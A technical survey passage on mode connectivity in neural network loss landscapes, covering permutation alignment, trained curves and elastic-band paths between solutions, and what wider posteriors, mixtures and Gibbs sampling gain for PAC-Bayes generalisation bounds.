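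The conjecture is well supported for pairs of wide networks on easy data sets. At normal widths on harder data, the known methods leave substantial barriers, and nobody knows whether better permutations exist. At very large widths the barriers nearly vanish even without alignment, so a low barrier after alignment is weak evidence that neuron order caused the original barrier.

### Aligning two Gaussian posteriors

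A PAC-Bayes posterior is a cloud of networks, and a low barrier between two centres does not guarantee that the clouds between them also perform well. Rossi, Singh and Hannagan (2023), in *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors*, align the whole clouds. For two diagonal Gaussians with means m₀ and m₁ and standard deviations s₀ and s₁, they look for the permutation P that minimises

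‖m₀ − Pm₁‖² + ‖s₀ − Ps₁‖²

This is the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Weight matching uses the same layer-by-layer algorithm, except that each score now includes a product of standard deviations as well as a product of means.

To measure the barrier, they interpolate between the means and standard deviations of the two distributions. A mixture that gradually shifts probability from the first distribution to the second could not reveal a barrier. Their performance measure, the log of the averaged predicted probability, is concave, so a mixture always scores at least as high as the linear interpolation between the two distributions' scores.

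The two-neuron network shows the difference between mixing two clouds and sliding one to the other. The clouds here have s = 0.1 and are centred at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and an output again counts as an error if it misses the target by more than 20%. Every mixture of the two has an error rate of 4.55%. But halfway along the slide, the cloud is centred at (0, 0), where practically every draw is wrong. Swapping the two neurons in one cloud makes the clouds coincide, and the error rate then stays at 4.55%.

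Rossi and colleagues trained pairs of posteriors by variational inference on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and evaluated 25 points on the path between each pair. The paths had clear barriers before alignment, but aligning the networks left no noticeable barrier for three-layer fully connected networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and almost none for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Wider networks generally had lower barriers. In wide ResNet-20s, ordinary SGD solutions had slightly lower barriers than the Gaussian approximations, perhaps because a diagonal Gaussian fits the local shape of the posterior poorly.

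The paper's barrier formula uses the log likelihood, for which higher is better, but it should use the loss. As printed, the formula gives a barrier of zero when performance is below the interpolated level everywhere between the two networks, because the largest difference is then the zero at each end of the path.

These experiments use a zero-mean Gaussian prior with the same variance for every weight, so permuting a posterior does not change its KL divergence from the prior. But they measure the performance of predictions averaged over many draws from the posterior. A PAC-Bayes bound concerns the average error of single draws, which would have to be measured separately along the aligned path.

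## Finding a curved low-loss path between two solutions

At normal widths, the straight line between two networks often still crosses a loss barrier after alignment. A curved path can sometimes avoid the barrier, and two methods from 2018 search for such paths without aligning the networks first. The two-neuron network shows what makes such a path possible.

### One spare neuron

The exact solutions (a, −a) and (−a, a) of the two-neuron network are isolated points, so no zero-loss path joins them, but a curve can have a lower maximum loss than the straight line. Any path between them must pass through a point where the two weights are equal, because w₁ − w₂ changes sign. There the network outputs zero for all positive inputs or all negative ones, so the loss is at least (50/3)a², or about 16.7a². The loss on the path through (a, 0) and (0, a) never exceeds this value, whereas on the straight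 line it reaches 33.3a².

Now add a third hidden neuron, also with an outgoing weight of 1. The fit is perfect whenever the positive weights sum to a and the negative ones to −a. Three straight moves then lead from (a, −a, 0) to its copy (−a, a, 0):

1. Move to (0, −a, a). The third neuron takes over from the first.
2. Move to (−a, 0, a). The first neuron takes over from the second.
3. Move to (−a, a, 0). The second neuron takes over from the third, which is idle again.

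During the first move the weights are ((1 − t)a, −a, ta), so the positive weights always sum to a. The same check works for the other two moves, so the loss is zero along the whole path. The six orderings of a, −a and 0 are the corners of a hexagon, and every exact solution lies on its edges. The path follows three of the six edges and is 1.5 times as long as the straight line between the two solutions.

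*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) describes the same exchange in a network that computes XOR. Şimşek and colleagues proved a general version in 2021. It concerns minimal networks, which have just enough neurons for a perfect fit, like the two-neuron network here. As *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* summarises the result, adding one neuron to each layer of a minimal network connects all the permuted copies of a perfect solution.

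### Training a curve between two networks

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, choose a simple family of curves and train the curve itself. Its ends are the trained networks w_A and w_B, and a third weight vector θ controls its shape. A quadratic Bezier curve is

φ(t) = (1 − t)² w_A + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² w_B

for t between 0 and 1. The alternative is a chain of two straight segments that meet at θ. In both cases the objective is the average loss along the curve,

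ℓ(θ) = average of L(φ(t)) over t drawn uniformly from 0 to 1

The procedure has four steps.

1. Train the two networks, then start θ at their midpoint.
2. Draw a random t, compute the weights φ(t), and find the gradient of the loss there on a batch of training examples.
3. Multiply this gradient by 2t(1 − t), which is how strongly θ affects φ(t) on the Bezier curve, and take a step with θ. On the chain, the factor is 2t before the bend and 2(1 − t) after it.
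4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until θ settles. For networks with batch normalisation, recompute the statistics at each point before testing it.

An epoch of training the curve usually takes less than 50% longer than an epoch of ordinary training. The table shows the highest training loss and the highest test error along each path, on a grid of 121 points. The loss includes the weight decay penalty.

| Network and data | The two networks | Straight line | Bezier curve | Chain with one bend |
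| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040, 7.0% | 2.57, 90.0% | 0.040, 7.0% | 0.045, 7.3% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015, 5.7% | 2.61, 80.0% | 0.022, 6.2% | 0.047, 7.4% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.035, 4.6% | 2.20, 66.6% | 0.038, 4.8% | 0.037, 10.4% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080, 24.4% | 5.53, 98.8% | 0.098, 26.1% | 0.109, 26.1% |

The training error on the three CIFAR-10 Bezier curves never exceeded 0.07%. The Wide ResNet chain had zero training error at every grid point, but its test error reached 10.4%, so a path can fit the training data perfectly and still pass through networks that generalise worse.

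One bend is not always enough to keep the loss at zero along the whole path. In the three-neuron network, a zero-loss path has to turn two corners of the hexagon. A chain with its single bend at (−0.618a, −0.618a, 1.236a) has a maximum loss of 1.86a², compared with 33.3a² for the straight line.

The paths are not unique. Garipov and colleagues trained two polygonal chains between the same pair of VGG-16 networks. The bends of both chains started at the same midpoint but ended up 29.6 apart in weight space, compared with a distance of 50 between the two networks.

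The paths also pass through networks that compute different functions. Averaging the predictions of 50 networks along a chain between two ResNet-164s gave an error of 21.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 22.0% for averaging only the two end networks. Averaging would not have reduced the error if all the networks computed the same function.

### Relaxing a string of points

Draxler and colleagues look for the path whose highest loss is as low as possible. They adapt the nudged elastic band, a method from molecular physics for finding the lowest-energy route between two stable states.

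1. Place a few points evenly on the straight line between the two solutions.
2. At each point, compute the downhill direction of the loss and remove the part that runs along the path. Without this correction, the points would slide down towards the solutions and leave the highest stretch empty.
3. Move each point in the corrected direction, then space the points evenly again.
4. After 1,000 or 2,000 such steps, measure the loss at nine places between each pair of neighbours. Insert a new point where the loss exceeds the interpolated value by more than 20% of the path's total range.

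They ran 14 rounds for each pair, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001. (Two misprints could mislead anyone coding this. One sentence says that the loss force acts parallel to the path, while the formula correctly makes it perpendicular, and the appendix reverses the inequality for inserting points.)

A high-loss path between two solutions can be replaced by a route through other solutions. If one path joins A to B and another joins B to C, together they join A to C, and the maximum loss along the combined path is the higher of the two paths' maximums. Nine paths can therefore connect ten solutions. Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks of each type, connected one of them to each of the others, and then tried to replace the connections with the highest loss. The table gives averages over the connections they kept.

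| Network and data | Training loss of the solutions | Highest training loss on the path | Test error of the solutions | Highest test error on the path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One convolutional layer, 12 channels, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |
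| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 23.7% | 24.6% |

An untrained network has a loss of 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, so most of these peaks are low. But the ResNet-56 peak on CIFAR-100 is seven times the loss of the solutions. All the peaks are upper limits, since a better search might find a path with a lower peak.

### A layer-wise method, and doubts about the 2018 results

In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) build a path from one network to the other in many small steps. Each step moves some layers slightly towards the second network, rescales them to their original variance, trains the network briefly to bring the loss back down, and rescales again. They rescale because averaging unrelated weights shrinks their variance, which makes further training harder. The order in which they move the layers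 matters most. Moving all layers at once works for a small network on MNIST but fails for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where they have to start moving the layers gradually, mostly from input to output.

For ResNet-18, the path has 35,000 steps and took 21 hours to compute on an H100 processor. In at least ten repetitions with different pairs of networks, the training loss peaked at about 0.04. This peak depends partly on a chosen threshold, because the brief training stops once a running average of the loss falls below 0.04. With more computation and tuning, one path stayed below 0.006. The method also connects MobileNets, EfficientNets and small vision transformers, as well as networks trained with different learning rates and weight decay. Along the ResNet-18 paths, the test loss rises even though the training loss stays low.

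Tian and colleagues also report that neither of the 2018 methods reliably connects independently trained networks. They ran Draxler and colleagues' code four times on ResNet-20 and got peak losses between 0.52 and 1.65, compared with an average of 0.032 in the original paper. That average covers only the connections that remained after the worst had been replaced, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

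The case against Garipov and colleagues is weaker. Their released training script uses the same random seed by default, so two runs start from the same weights, and Tian and colleagues conclude that the published paths join closely related networks. When Tian and colleagues tried to connect two VGG-16 networks with different seeds, the peak was above 1.15. But they tried only once, and the script uses PyTorch, whereas the 2018 paper says its curve experiments used TensorFlow. Sharing the initial weights would not have made the task trivial either, because Frankle and colleagues found high barriers between VGG-16 networks that started from the same weights.

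### A proof from idle neurons

Trained networks often have spare capacity, and Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, use this to prove that a low-loss path can connect two solutions. They call a solution ε-dropout stable if one can remove at least half the neurons in each hidden layer, rescale the rest, and raise the loss by at most ε. The same limit must hold when one thins only the last few hidden layers. The definition requires only one suitable set of neurons to remove, and training need not have used dropout, which switches off neurons at random.

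By the theorem, any two such solutions A and B are joined by a path whose loss never exceeds the higher of their two losses by more than ε. For example, if thinning raises the loss by at most 0.02, the loss along the path is at most 0.02 above the higher of the two. The proof uses two kinds of weight change. The loss is convex in the output layer's weights, so moving those weights in a straight line never raises the loss above its higher endpoint. Changing the incoming weights of a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero has no effect on the loss. With one hidden layer, the path goes as follows.

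1. Move A's outgoing weights to those of its thinned version. Half the neurons are now idle.
2. Give the idle neurons the incoming weights of the neurons that B's thinned version keeps.
3. Move the outgoing weights from A's neurons to B's. A's neurons are now idle.
4. Use the idle neurons as temporary places to put B's neurons in their original order, as the third neuron did in the example above.
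5. Restore the rest of B by reversing step 1 for B.

The path includes its own permutation, so no alignment is necessary. In deeper networks, the number of straight segments grows in proportion to the depth. Ten segments are enough at any depth under a stronger assumption about how robust later layers are to noise in an earlier one. Kuditipudi and colleagues built such a path between two VGG-11 networks trained with dropout on CIFAR-10. The training loss stayed fairly low along the path but reached 2.34 on the straight line between the networks.

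Other theorems assume extreme width instead of dropout stability. According to *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Nguyen proved that every low-loss region is connected in certain networks if the first hidden layer has about as many neurons as there are training examples. T-600, the digit classifier in the earlier calculations, had 600 hidden neurons and 55,000 training examples, so such a theorem does not cover it.

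### Paths along continuous symmetries

*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* also constructs some paths exactly, without any search. If a continuous symmetry turns one solution into another, applying it gradually gives a path of constant loss. For rescaling by c, the path multiplies the incoming weights by cᵗ and divides the outgoing weights by cᵗ as t goes from 0 to 1.

The one-neuron network a ReLU(wx) from earlier has zero loss whenever aw = 1. The midpoint of the straight line between the solutions (0.1, 10) and (10, 0.1) is (5.05, 5.05), where the loss is about 300. The rescaling path between them follows the curve aw = 1, so the loss is zero all along it.

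Rescaling cannot swap two neurons in a ReLU network, because a permutation is a discrete jump from one copy of the network to another. Connecting the two copies with a path requires something more, such as the idle neurons in the proof above. All the networks on a symmetry path compute the same function, unlike those on the curves that Garipov and colleagues found.

The paper shows that for a linear network with l square, invertible weight matrices, the zero-loss set has 2^(l−1) separate pieces at any width. With three layers of one weight each, there are four pieces, and adding a skip connection merges two of them, leaving three. This suggests one way residual connections could make solutions easier to join, but the proof covers only this three-weight network.

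Another theorem in the paper concerns the curvature of the path, meaning how sharply it bends in weight space, not how steeply the loss rises around it. If a constant-loss path bends only slightly, the straight line between its ends should stay close to low-loss points. The theorem needs an extra condition to exclude long detours. For example, a path can follow a circle of radius 1 almost all the way around, leaving a gap of 0.2 between its ends. The formula gives a distance of at most 0.005 from the middle of the gap to the path, but the actual distance is 0.1.

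### Different optimisers and training settings

Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, tested whether curves also join networks trained in different ways. They trained a reference VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and six variants, each with one change:

- a batch size of 4,000 instead of 100
- the Adam optimiser instead of SGD
- a different learning-rate schedule
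- a hundredth of the weight decay
- larger initial weights
- no data augmentation

A chain with one bend joined the reference network to each of the six variants, and accuracy fell only slightly along each chain. Together, the six chains connect all 21 pairs of networks through the reference. In a separate experiment, points on a curve between two snapshots from one training run had a lower training loss than the snapshots but generalised worse.

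Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, compare AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, with the newer Muon. With weight decay λ, any solution AdamW converges to has weights of at most 1/λ in absolute value, while Muon limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix to 1/λ. They prove that, for each limit, the perfect solutions of a wide enough ReLU network with one hidden layer form a connected set. For Muon, the hidden layer needs at least four times as many neurons as there are different subsets of the training inputs on which a neuron can be active, and this number can be extremely large.

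In narrow networks, the choice of optimiser can affect whether a low-loss path connects two solutions. Zhang and colleagues construct a data set for a network with two hidden neurons on which AdamW and Muon are confined to separate pieces of the zero-loss set. Any path between those pieces reaches a loss of at least ½.

They also trained GPT-2 models with about 30 million weights on five text collections, aligned pairs of them, and added one trained bend to the line between them. This lowered the barrier in validation loss from 0.26–0.45 to 0.04–0.06 for pairs trained with AdamW, and from 0.18–0.43 to 0.01–0.06 for pairs trained with Muon. On a path between an AdamW model (loss 3.51) and a Muon model (loss 3.48), the highest loss they report is 3.55. So a path with a single bend can keep the loss low between independently trained language models, at least after alignment.

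### From sampled pairs to the whole low-loss set

In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious claim, conjecturing that all low-loss weight settings of a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 97 form one connected region. (Grokking is when a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.) They used the layer-wise method to join pairs of trained networks by paths whose loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85%. Ten repetitions gave nearly the same result.

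If ten independent random pairs of solutions from one training procedure all connect, this shows, with 95% confidence, only that at least 74% of the procedure's solutions lie in one connected region. If the solutions fall into separate regions and the largest contains a fraction p of them, two random solutions lie in the same region with probability at most p. All ten pairs then connect with probability at most p¹⁰, which is less than 5% if p is below 0.74. A hundred successes out of a hundred would raise the 74% to 97%. The calculation assumes that the loss threshold was fixed in advance and that the loss is also low between the computed points on each path. For the layer-wise method, Tian and colleagues checked between these points on three combinations of network and data set and found no barriers.

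Even a 97% connection rate would apply only to solutions that this training procedure finds. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that for a hidden layer of any width, there is a data set whose zero-loss solutions are not all connected. A network with two hidden neurons generates the data, so spare neurons alone do not guarantee connectivity. Gradient descent may rarely reach the isolated solutions, so sampling pairs could miss them.

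A connected region can also contain networks that generalise badly. In the grokking study, Tian and colleagues changed only how they divided the sums between training and validation, keeping x + y and y + x in the same set. The networks still fitted the training sums, but validation accuracy remained low in ten runs with different seeds and splits.

### Low paths can be narrow

A path of constant loss guarantees only one flat direction at each point, the direction along the path. The loss may rise steeply in every other direction, in which case a Gaussian cloud around the path would need to be narrow to keep the average loss low.

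The three-neuron path is equally wide at its corners and in the middle of its edges. Adding Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation s to all three weights raises the average loss by 50s² in both places. But along the curve aw = 1, the loss stays at zero while the sharpness rises from 2 at (1, 1) to about 100 at (0.1, 10), as in the earlier rescaling example.

Garipov and colleagues give a more extreme example that joins any two ReLU classifiers without batch normalisation. Multiplying a network's weights by a factor t between 0 and 1, and the biases in layer i by t^i, shrinks the class scores but does not change which score is highest. Lowering t from 1 to 0 in each network gives two paths that meet at the origin. Everywhere except at the origin, the error rate is no higher than that of the worse network. The training loss rises, however, because the predicted probabilities become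 nearly uniform. In a network without biases, noise of size s around the shrunken weights has the same effect on the error rate as noise of size s/t around the original weights. At t = 0.01, noise of 0.01 is as harmful as noise of 1 around the original weights. The error rate can therefore stay constant along a path that becomes arbitrarily narrow.

*The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) also gives evidence that low-loss valleys can be narrow, from a trained network with 136 weights. The loss was low at the points computed with the elastic-band method but much higher on the short straight lines between them, which the paper attributes to sharp, curved valleys. The computed points alone therefore did not show that a continuous low-loss path existed.

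Someone who wants to use a path in a bound can measure its width by adding Gaussian noise to the weights at evenly spaced points along it, including some between the computed ones. The noise has the standard deviation planned for the posterior, and the training error is averaged over many draws. If the error at some point rises well above its level at the ends, the posterior has to be narrower there, which increases the KL divergence.

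## Widening the posterior beyond one Gaussian and what it gains

A curved low-loss path can be wide enough for a posterior's noise and still not help a Gaussian posterior, which cannot follow the curve. Other distributions can, and the PAC-Bayes theorem allows any of them as Q. How much they improve the bound depends on how many nats they remove from the KL term.

### Why one Gaussian cannot cover two separated solutions

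Let q be the density of a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Let x and y be two weight settings with midpoint m, and write ‖v‖² for vᵀΣ⁻¹v, which measures length in units of the Gaussian's width.

1. For any three points, the parallelogram law gives

   ‖m − μ‖² = ½‖x − μ‖² + ½‖y − μ‖² − ¼‖x − y‖²

2. The log density is a constant minus half the squared distance from μ, so

   ln q(m) = ½ ln q(x) + ½ ln q(y) + ⅛‖x − y‖²

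3. The last term is never negative. Therefore q(m) ≥ √(q(x) q(y)), so the density at the midpoint is at least the geometric mean of the densities at the ends.

In high dimensions the density at one point means little, because nearly all draws lie far from the centre. The Prékopa–Leindler inequality extends the result to whole regions. For any two sets of networks A and B, the set of all midpoints between them has probability at least √(Q(A) Q(B)) under Q. Suppose A and B together contain all the good networks, and every midpoint between them is bad. A Gaussian that gives A and B equal probability then produces bad networks at least a third of the time. A Gaussian with only 5% bad draws gives the less likely of the two sets a probability below 0.3%.

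In the two-neuron network with a = 1, a Gaussian can be centred at (0, 0), midway between the two solutions, and stretched along the line between them, with negligible width across it. Its draws have the form (t, −t) and are right when |t| lies between 0.8 and 1.2. With the best standard deviation for t, which is 0.99, 80.6% of draws are wrong. With a round Gaussian of s = 0.1 centred on one solution, 4.55% of draws are wrong.

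The same inequality applies to every pair of points on a curved path, so a Gaussian that covers the path also covers the midpoint of each pair, whether or not the loss is low there.

### The price of a mixture along a path

A mixture of Gaussians can follow a curve because each component covers only a short stretch of it. The calculations below, in nats, for mixtures and stretched Gaussians are new.

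By the mixture identity, the KL divergence of a mixture of K equally weighted components is at most ln K nats below the average KL divergence of its components. For K = 1,000, this is 6.9 nats, or about 0.00013 nats per example with 55,000 training examples. A reduction of that size would lower the 16.1% bound for T-600 by 0.013 percentage points.

Adding components soon stops helping because neighbouring Gaussians overlap. Spreading a Gaussian of standard deviation s evenly along a path of length ℓ lowers the KL term by about ln(ℓ/(4.13s)) nats, which is the entropy of a uniform distribution over the path minus the entropy of the original Gaussian in that direction. The two VGG-16 networks that Garipov and colleagues connected with polygonal chains were 50 apart in weight space. A path of that length lowers the KL term by 5.5 nats for s = 0.05 and 7.1 nats for s = 0.01, and doubling the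 length lowers it by only another 0.7.

The components also need similar KL divergences to begin with. If they do not overlap, the best weights give the mixture a divergence of

−ln [ exp(−KL₁) + exp(−KL₂) + … + exp(−KL_K) ]

so a component 10 nats above the best one saves less than 0.00005 nats. This rules out most paths when the prior sits at the initialisation. A second network like T-600, trained from different initial weights, would be about 235,000 nats further from the first network's prior.

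A mixture does not need the path. As Rossi and colleagues point out, mixing only changes how often each component is sampled, so a barrier between components does no harm. The path supplies additional good components, but any other source of them would work equally well.

### The price of stretching along a line

If two solutions are linearly connected after alignment, a single Gaussian can stretch along the line between them. Widening it from s to the prior's width σ in that direction saves

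ln(σ/s) − ½ + s²/(2σ²)

which is always less than ln(σ/s). For σ = 0.05 and s = 0.00135, the values for the sharp direction in the earlier example, the saving is 3.1 nats. Stretching beyond σ raises the KL divergence again.

A low-loss line can help more by letting the centre of Q move. If two solutions a and b are equally far from the prior's centre, moving the centre of Q from one of them to their midpoint reduces the KL divergence by ‖a − b‖²/(8σ²) nats, by the parallelogram law. With σ = 0.05 and solutions 5 apart, the gain is 1,250 nats, provided that Q fits the data equally well around the midpoint. Stretching Q along the line until its standard deviation reached both solutions would add 1,246 nats, so Q should stay narrow. An optimiser that already tunes the centre of Q, as in the procedure of Dziugaite and Roy, doesn't need a second network for this gain because it can move the centre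 directly towards the prior's.

The table compares the savings from widening with the saving from copies. The simplex in the third row is a higher-dimensional version of a path, described below.

| Change to the posterior | Largest saving (nats) | Per example, 55,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 clouds along a path | 6.9 | 0.00013 |
| Stretching along one sharp direction | 3.1 | 0.00006 |
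| Spreading over a ten-dimensional simplex, s = 0.05 | 27 | 0.0005 |
| All orderings of 600 neurons, with an invariant prior | 3,242 | 0.059 |

A 5% bound for T-600 would require saving about 4,840 nats. To save that much, a mixture would need around 10²¹⁰⁰ separate components, and a stretched Gaussian would need about 1,560 independent sharp directions. There are enough permutations to make a difference to the bound, but a one-dimensional path is too small to do so. Connectivity could change the bound by a similar amount only if the low-loss region extended over thousands of dimensions that a diagonal Gaussian does not already cover.

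### Covariances that follow the curvature

A full covariance matrix lets a Gaussian stretch in directions that are not parallel to the weight axes. In the earlier one-neuron example, at a = 1, w = 1, a diagonal Gaussian adds 4.62 nats to the objective. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 2 and 0. With a full covariance matrix, the flat direction adds nothing and the other adds ½ ln 201, or 2.65 nats. A full matrix is never worse than a diagonal one in this quadratic approximation, but for 471,000 weights it would have over 100 billion distinct entries.

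As a compromise, Pitas let the incoming weights of each neuron correlate with one another but not with those of other neurons. He estimated the curvature for a whole layer from the average of aaᵀ, where a is the vector of inputs to that layer, and then used the closed-form covariance. This method needs one small matrix per layer, and sampling takes little compute.

For medium to low training error, the bounds improved by 8.2% on MNIST with ten classes, 7.5% with five and 4.4% with two. The comparison favoured the diagonal Gaussian because Pitas had fitted its prior variances to the data. The correlations within neurons therefore helped more than the best possible diagonal prior did. Still, an 8% improvement would only lower a 20% bound to about 18.4%.

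### Low-loss simplexes

Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, extended paths to more dimensions. A simplex is the region spanned by a set of corner points, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. Their method builds simplexes whose interiors have low loss:

1. Train several networks separately and keep their weights fixed as corners.
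2. Add a new corner θ that all the simplexes share.
3. Draw five random weight settings from the simplexes, average their training losses, and subtract a small multiple of the logarithm of the total volume.
4. Move θ downhill on this objective. Once it settles, fix it and add the next corner.

The volume term stops the new corners from collapsing onto the old ones. For two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, the volume peaked at about 10⁵, then fell to 10⁻⁴ when Benton and colleagues added an eleventh connecting point. They conclude that the low-loss region has at least ten dimensions. They tested 25 random networks from each set of simplexes, and all had training accuracy above 98%. In another experiment, they joined seven networks through nine connecting points.

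Replacing a Gaussian of width s in k directions with a uniform distribution over a simplex of volume V in the same directions lowers the KL divergence from the prior by about ln V − k ln(4.13s) nats. With V = 10⁵ and k = 10, the reduction is 27 nats for s = 0.05 and 43 nats for s = 0.01. This assumes that the prior density is about the same throughout the simplex and that the noise is harmless in all other directions, which Benton and colleagues did not test. With 50,000 examples, even a reduction of 43 nats is less than 0.001 nats per example.

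The ten dimensions are a lower limit set by what the search can find. A simplex also has flat sides, so it misses low-loss regions that bend. The experiment shows that the low-loss region is more than a thin tunnel, but not that it has the thousands of dimensions needed to change a bound much.

### Sampling from the best possible posterior

Instead of choosing a shape for Q, one can ask which distribution minimises the bound. For a bound that adds the training loss and the KL divergence with fixed weights, the answer is the Gibbs posterior, whose density is proportional to

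P(w) exp(−βL̂(w))

where L̂ is the training loss and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly Q favours a good fit. At β = 0 it equals the prior. As β grows, it concentrates on the networks with the lowest loss. It covers every path, simplex and copy in proportion to the prior, so no hand-made mixture can beat it on this objective.

Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, estimated how much a diagonal Gaussian loses in comparison. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples by simulating a particle that moves over the loss surface with random pushes. The difficulty is the KL divergence, which has no closed form. They obtain it from an identity of statistical physics:

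KL = ∫₀^β [ average loss at γ − average loss at β ] dγ

The average loss at γ is the mean training loss of networks sampled from the Gibbs posterior with inverse temperature γ. Running the sampler at a series of temperatures therefore gives the KL divergence as an area under the curve of average loss against γ.

For example, suppose that a fraction e⁻¹⁰⁰ of the prior's networks fit the data perfectly and all the others have a loss of ½. The good networks start to dominate when the weight of the others, e^(−β/2), falls to e⁻¹⁰⁰, which happens at β = 200. The average loss is about ½ before that point and about zero after it. The area under the curve of average loss against β is therefore ½ × 200 = 100 nats, which is the negative logarithm of the fraction of good networks.

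Ujváry and colleagues used small networks on 60,000 MNIST images, with the prior centred at a random initialisation. The networks had 15,742 weights for the odd-versus-even task and 118,282 for the ten-digit task.

| Task and posterior | Training error | KL (nats) | Test error | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odd or even, diagonal Gaussian | 9.6% | 630 | 9.3% | 16.4% |
| Odd or even, sampled | 4.0% | 1,170 | 4.2% | 10.8% |
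| Ten digits, diagonal Gaussian | 12.4% | 1,176 | 12.0% | 20.7% |
| Ten digits, sampled | 6.5% | 2,004 | 6.9% | 17.6% |

The sampled posteriors have a much higher KL divergence than the Gaussians, but they give better bounds because they fit the data much better. A Gaussian would presumably need an even higher KL divergence to fit the data this well, which is why the Gaussian with the best bound has a higher training error.

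These bounds depend on the sampler having converged, which nobody can fully verify. The samples are also correlated, so Ujváry and colleagues kept only 1,000 to 3,000 of 19,800 and treated them as independent. A more cautious calculation, which assumes only that the samples are not much further from the Gibbs posterior than the Gaussian is, gives 11.8% instead of 10.8%. (Their lowest estimate, 7.0%, is hard to reconcile with the printed training error and KL divergence, which give 9.2% before any sampling correction.)

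For the smooth loss that the sampler uses, the Gaussian's bound was lower than the Gibbs posterior's in four of six settings, even though the Gibbs posterior should give the lower one. Ujváry and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the KL divergence. If so, the true gain from leaving the diagonal Gaussian is larger than the table shows.

### The same area at a larger scale

In *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025) build their bound on the same identity and use it to explain why two networks with almost no training error can generalise very differently. A large network fits both true and random labels at high β, but at low β its training loss is already much lower on true labels, so the area and the bound are smaller. With 8,000 MNIST images and true labels, the training error fell from 0.5 at β =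 0 to 0.17 at β = 500 and 0.1 at β = 1,000.

Their prior is a Gaussian centred at zero with the same variance for every weight, so it is permutation-invariant. The area depends only on average training losses, which are therefore the same around every permuted copy. A sampler that stays near one copy gives the same area as one that visits them all, so the resulting KL divergence is already that of the symmetrised posterior, and no further subtraction is needed or allowed.

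On the full ten-digit MNIST task, their bound for a fully connected network is 24.7%, with a test error of 3.4%. The best bound they quote for a diagonal Gaussian with a prior chosen without data is 31.6%, with a test error of 9.2%. For a convolutional network, the two bounds are 20.3% and 21.7%, respectively.

These bounds are not guaranteed to hold. Maurer and colleagues calculate that a rigorous version would need steps of about 10⁻⁷, which are too small to be practical, so they multiply the area by a calibration factor instead. To find the factor, they train on random labels in a two-class task, where the true error is known to be 50%, and choose the smallest value that brings the bound up to 50%. For MNIST with 8,000 images the factor was 0.77, so the calibration lowers the estimated KL divergence. The bound can equal the true error even when the actual KL divergence is larger than the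 calibrated value, so the method assumes that the theorem is tight and that the estimate has the same relative error on random and real labels. The calibrated bounds stayed above the test error in every case they tried.

### The prior's total probability of good networks

There is a limit to what any widening can achieve. Let C be the set of all weight settings that make no training errors. If Q is the prior restricted to C, its density is P(w)/P(C) on C and zero elsewhere, so

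KL(Q‖P) = −ln P(C)

Any other posterior with no training errors has this divergence plus its own divergence from the restricted prior, which cannot be negative. So −ln P(C) is the smallest KL divergence possible at zero training error. For zero training error the small kl is −ln(1 − e), and the theorem becomes

e(Q) ≤ 1 − exp( −[ −ln P(C) + ln(2√m/δ) ] / m )

In the two-neuron example with a 20% tolerance, C consists of two squares, one around each solution. A standard Gaussian prior gives each square a probability of 0.0094. The table compares this optimum with the earlier posteriors for 100 training examples.

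| Posterior | KL (nats) | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One Gaussian, s = 0.05 | 5.99 | 11.3% |
| The same Gaussian and its copy | 5.30 | 10.7% |
| Prior restricted to one square | 4.67 | 10.1% |
| Prior restricted to both squares | 3.98 | 9.5% |

The copy accounts for 0.69 nats of the total saving and the better shape for the other 1.32.

Whether a network makes training errors depends only on its function, so P(C) is the same whether computed over weights or over functions, and it needs no correction for symmetries. In the terms of Honavar and colleagues, restricting the prior to C does not change the relative probabilities of weight settings that compute the same function, so the whole divergence comes from choosing among functions.

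*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) uses a bound of this type. P(C) is the marginal likelihood of the training labels, the probability that a network with random weights gets them all right. This probability is far too small to estimate by sampling networks. The usual substitute is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers get wider. Its marginal likelihood can be approximated.

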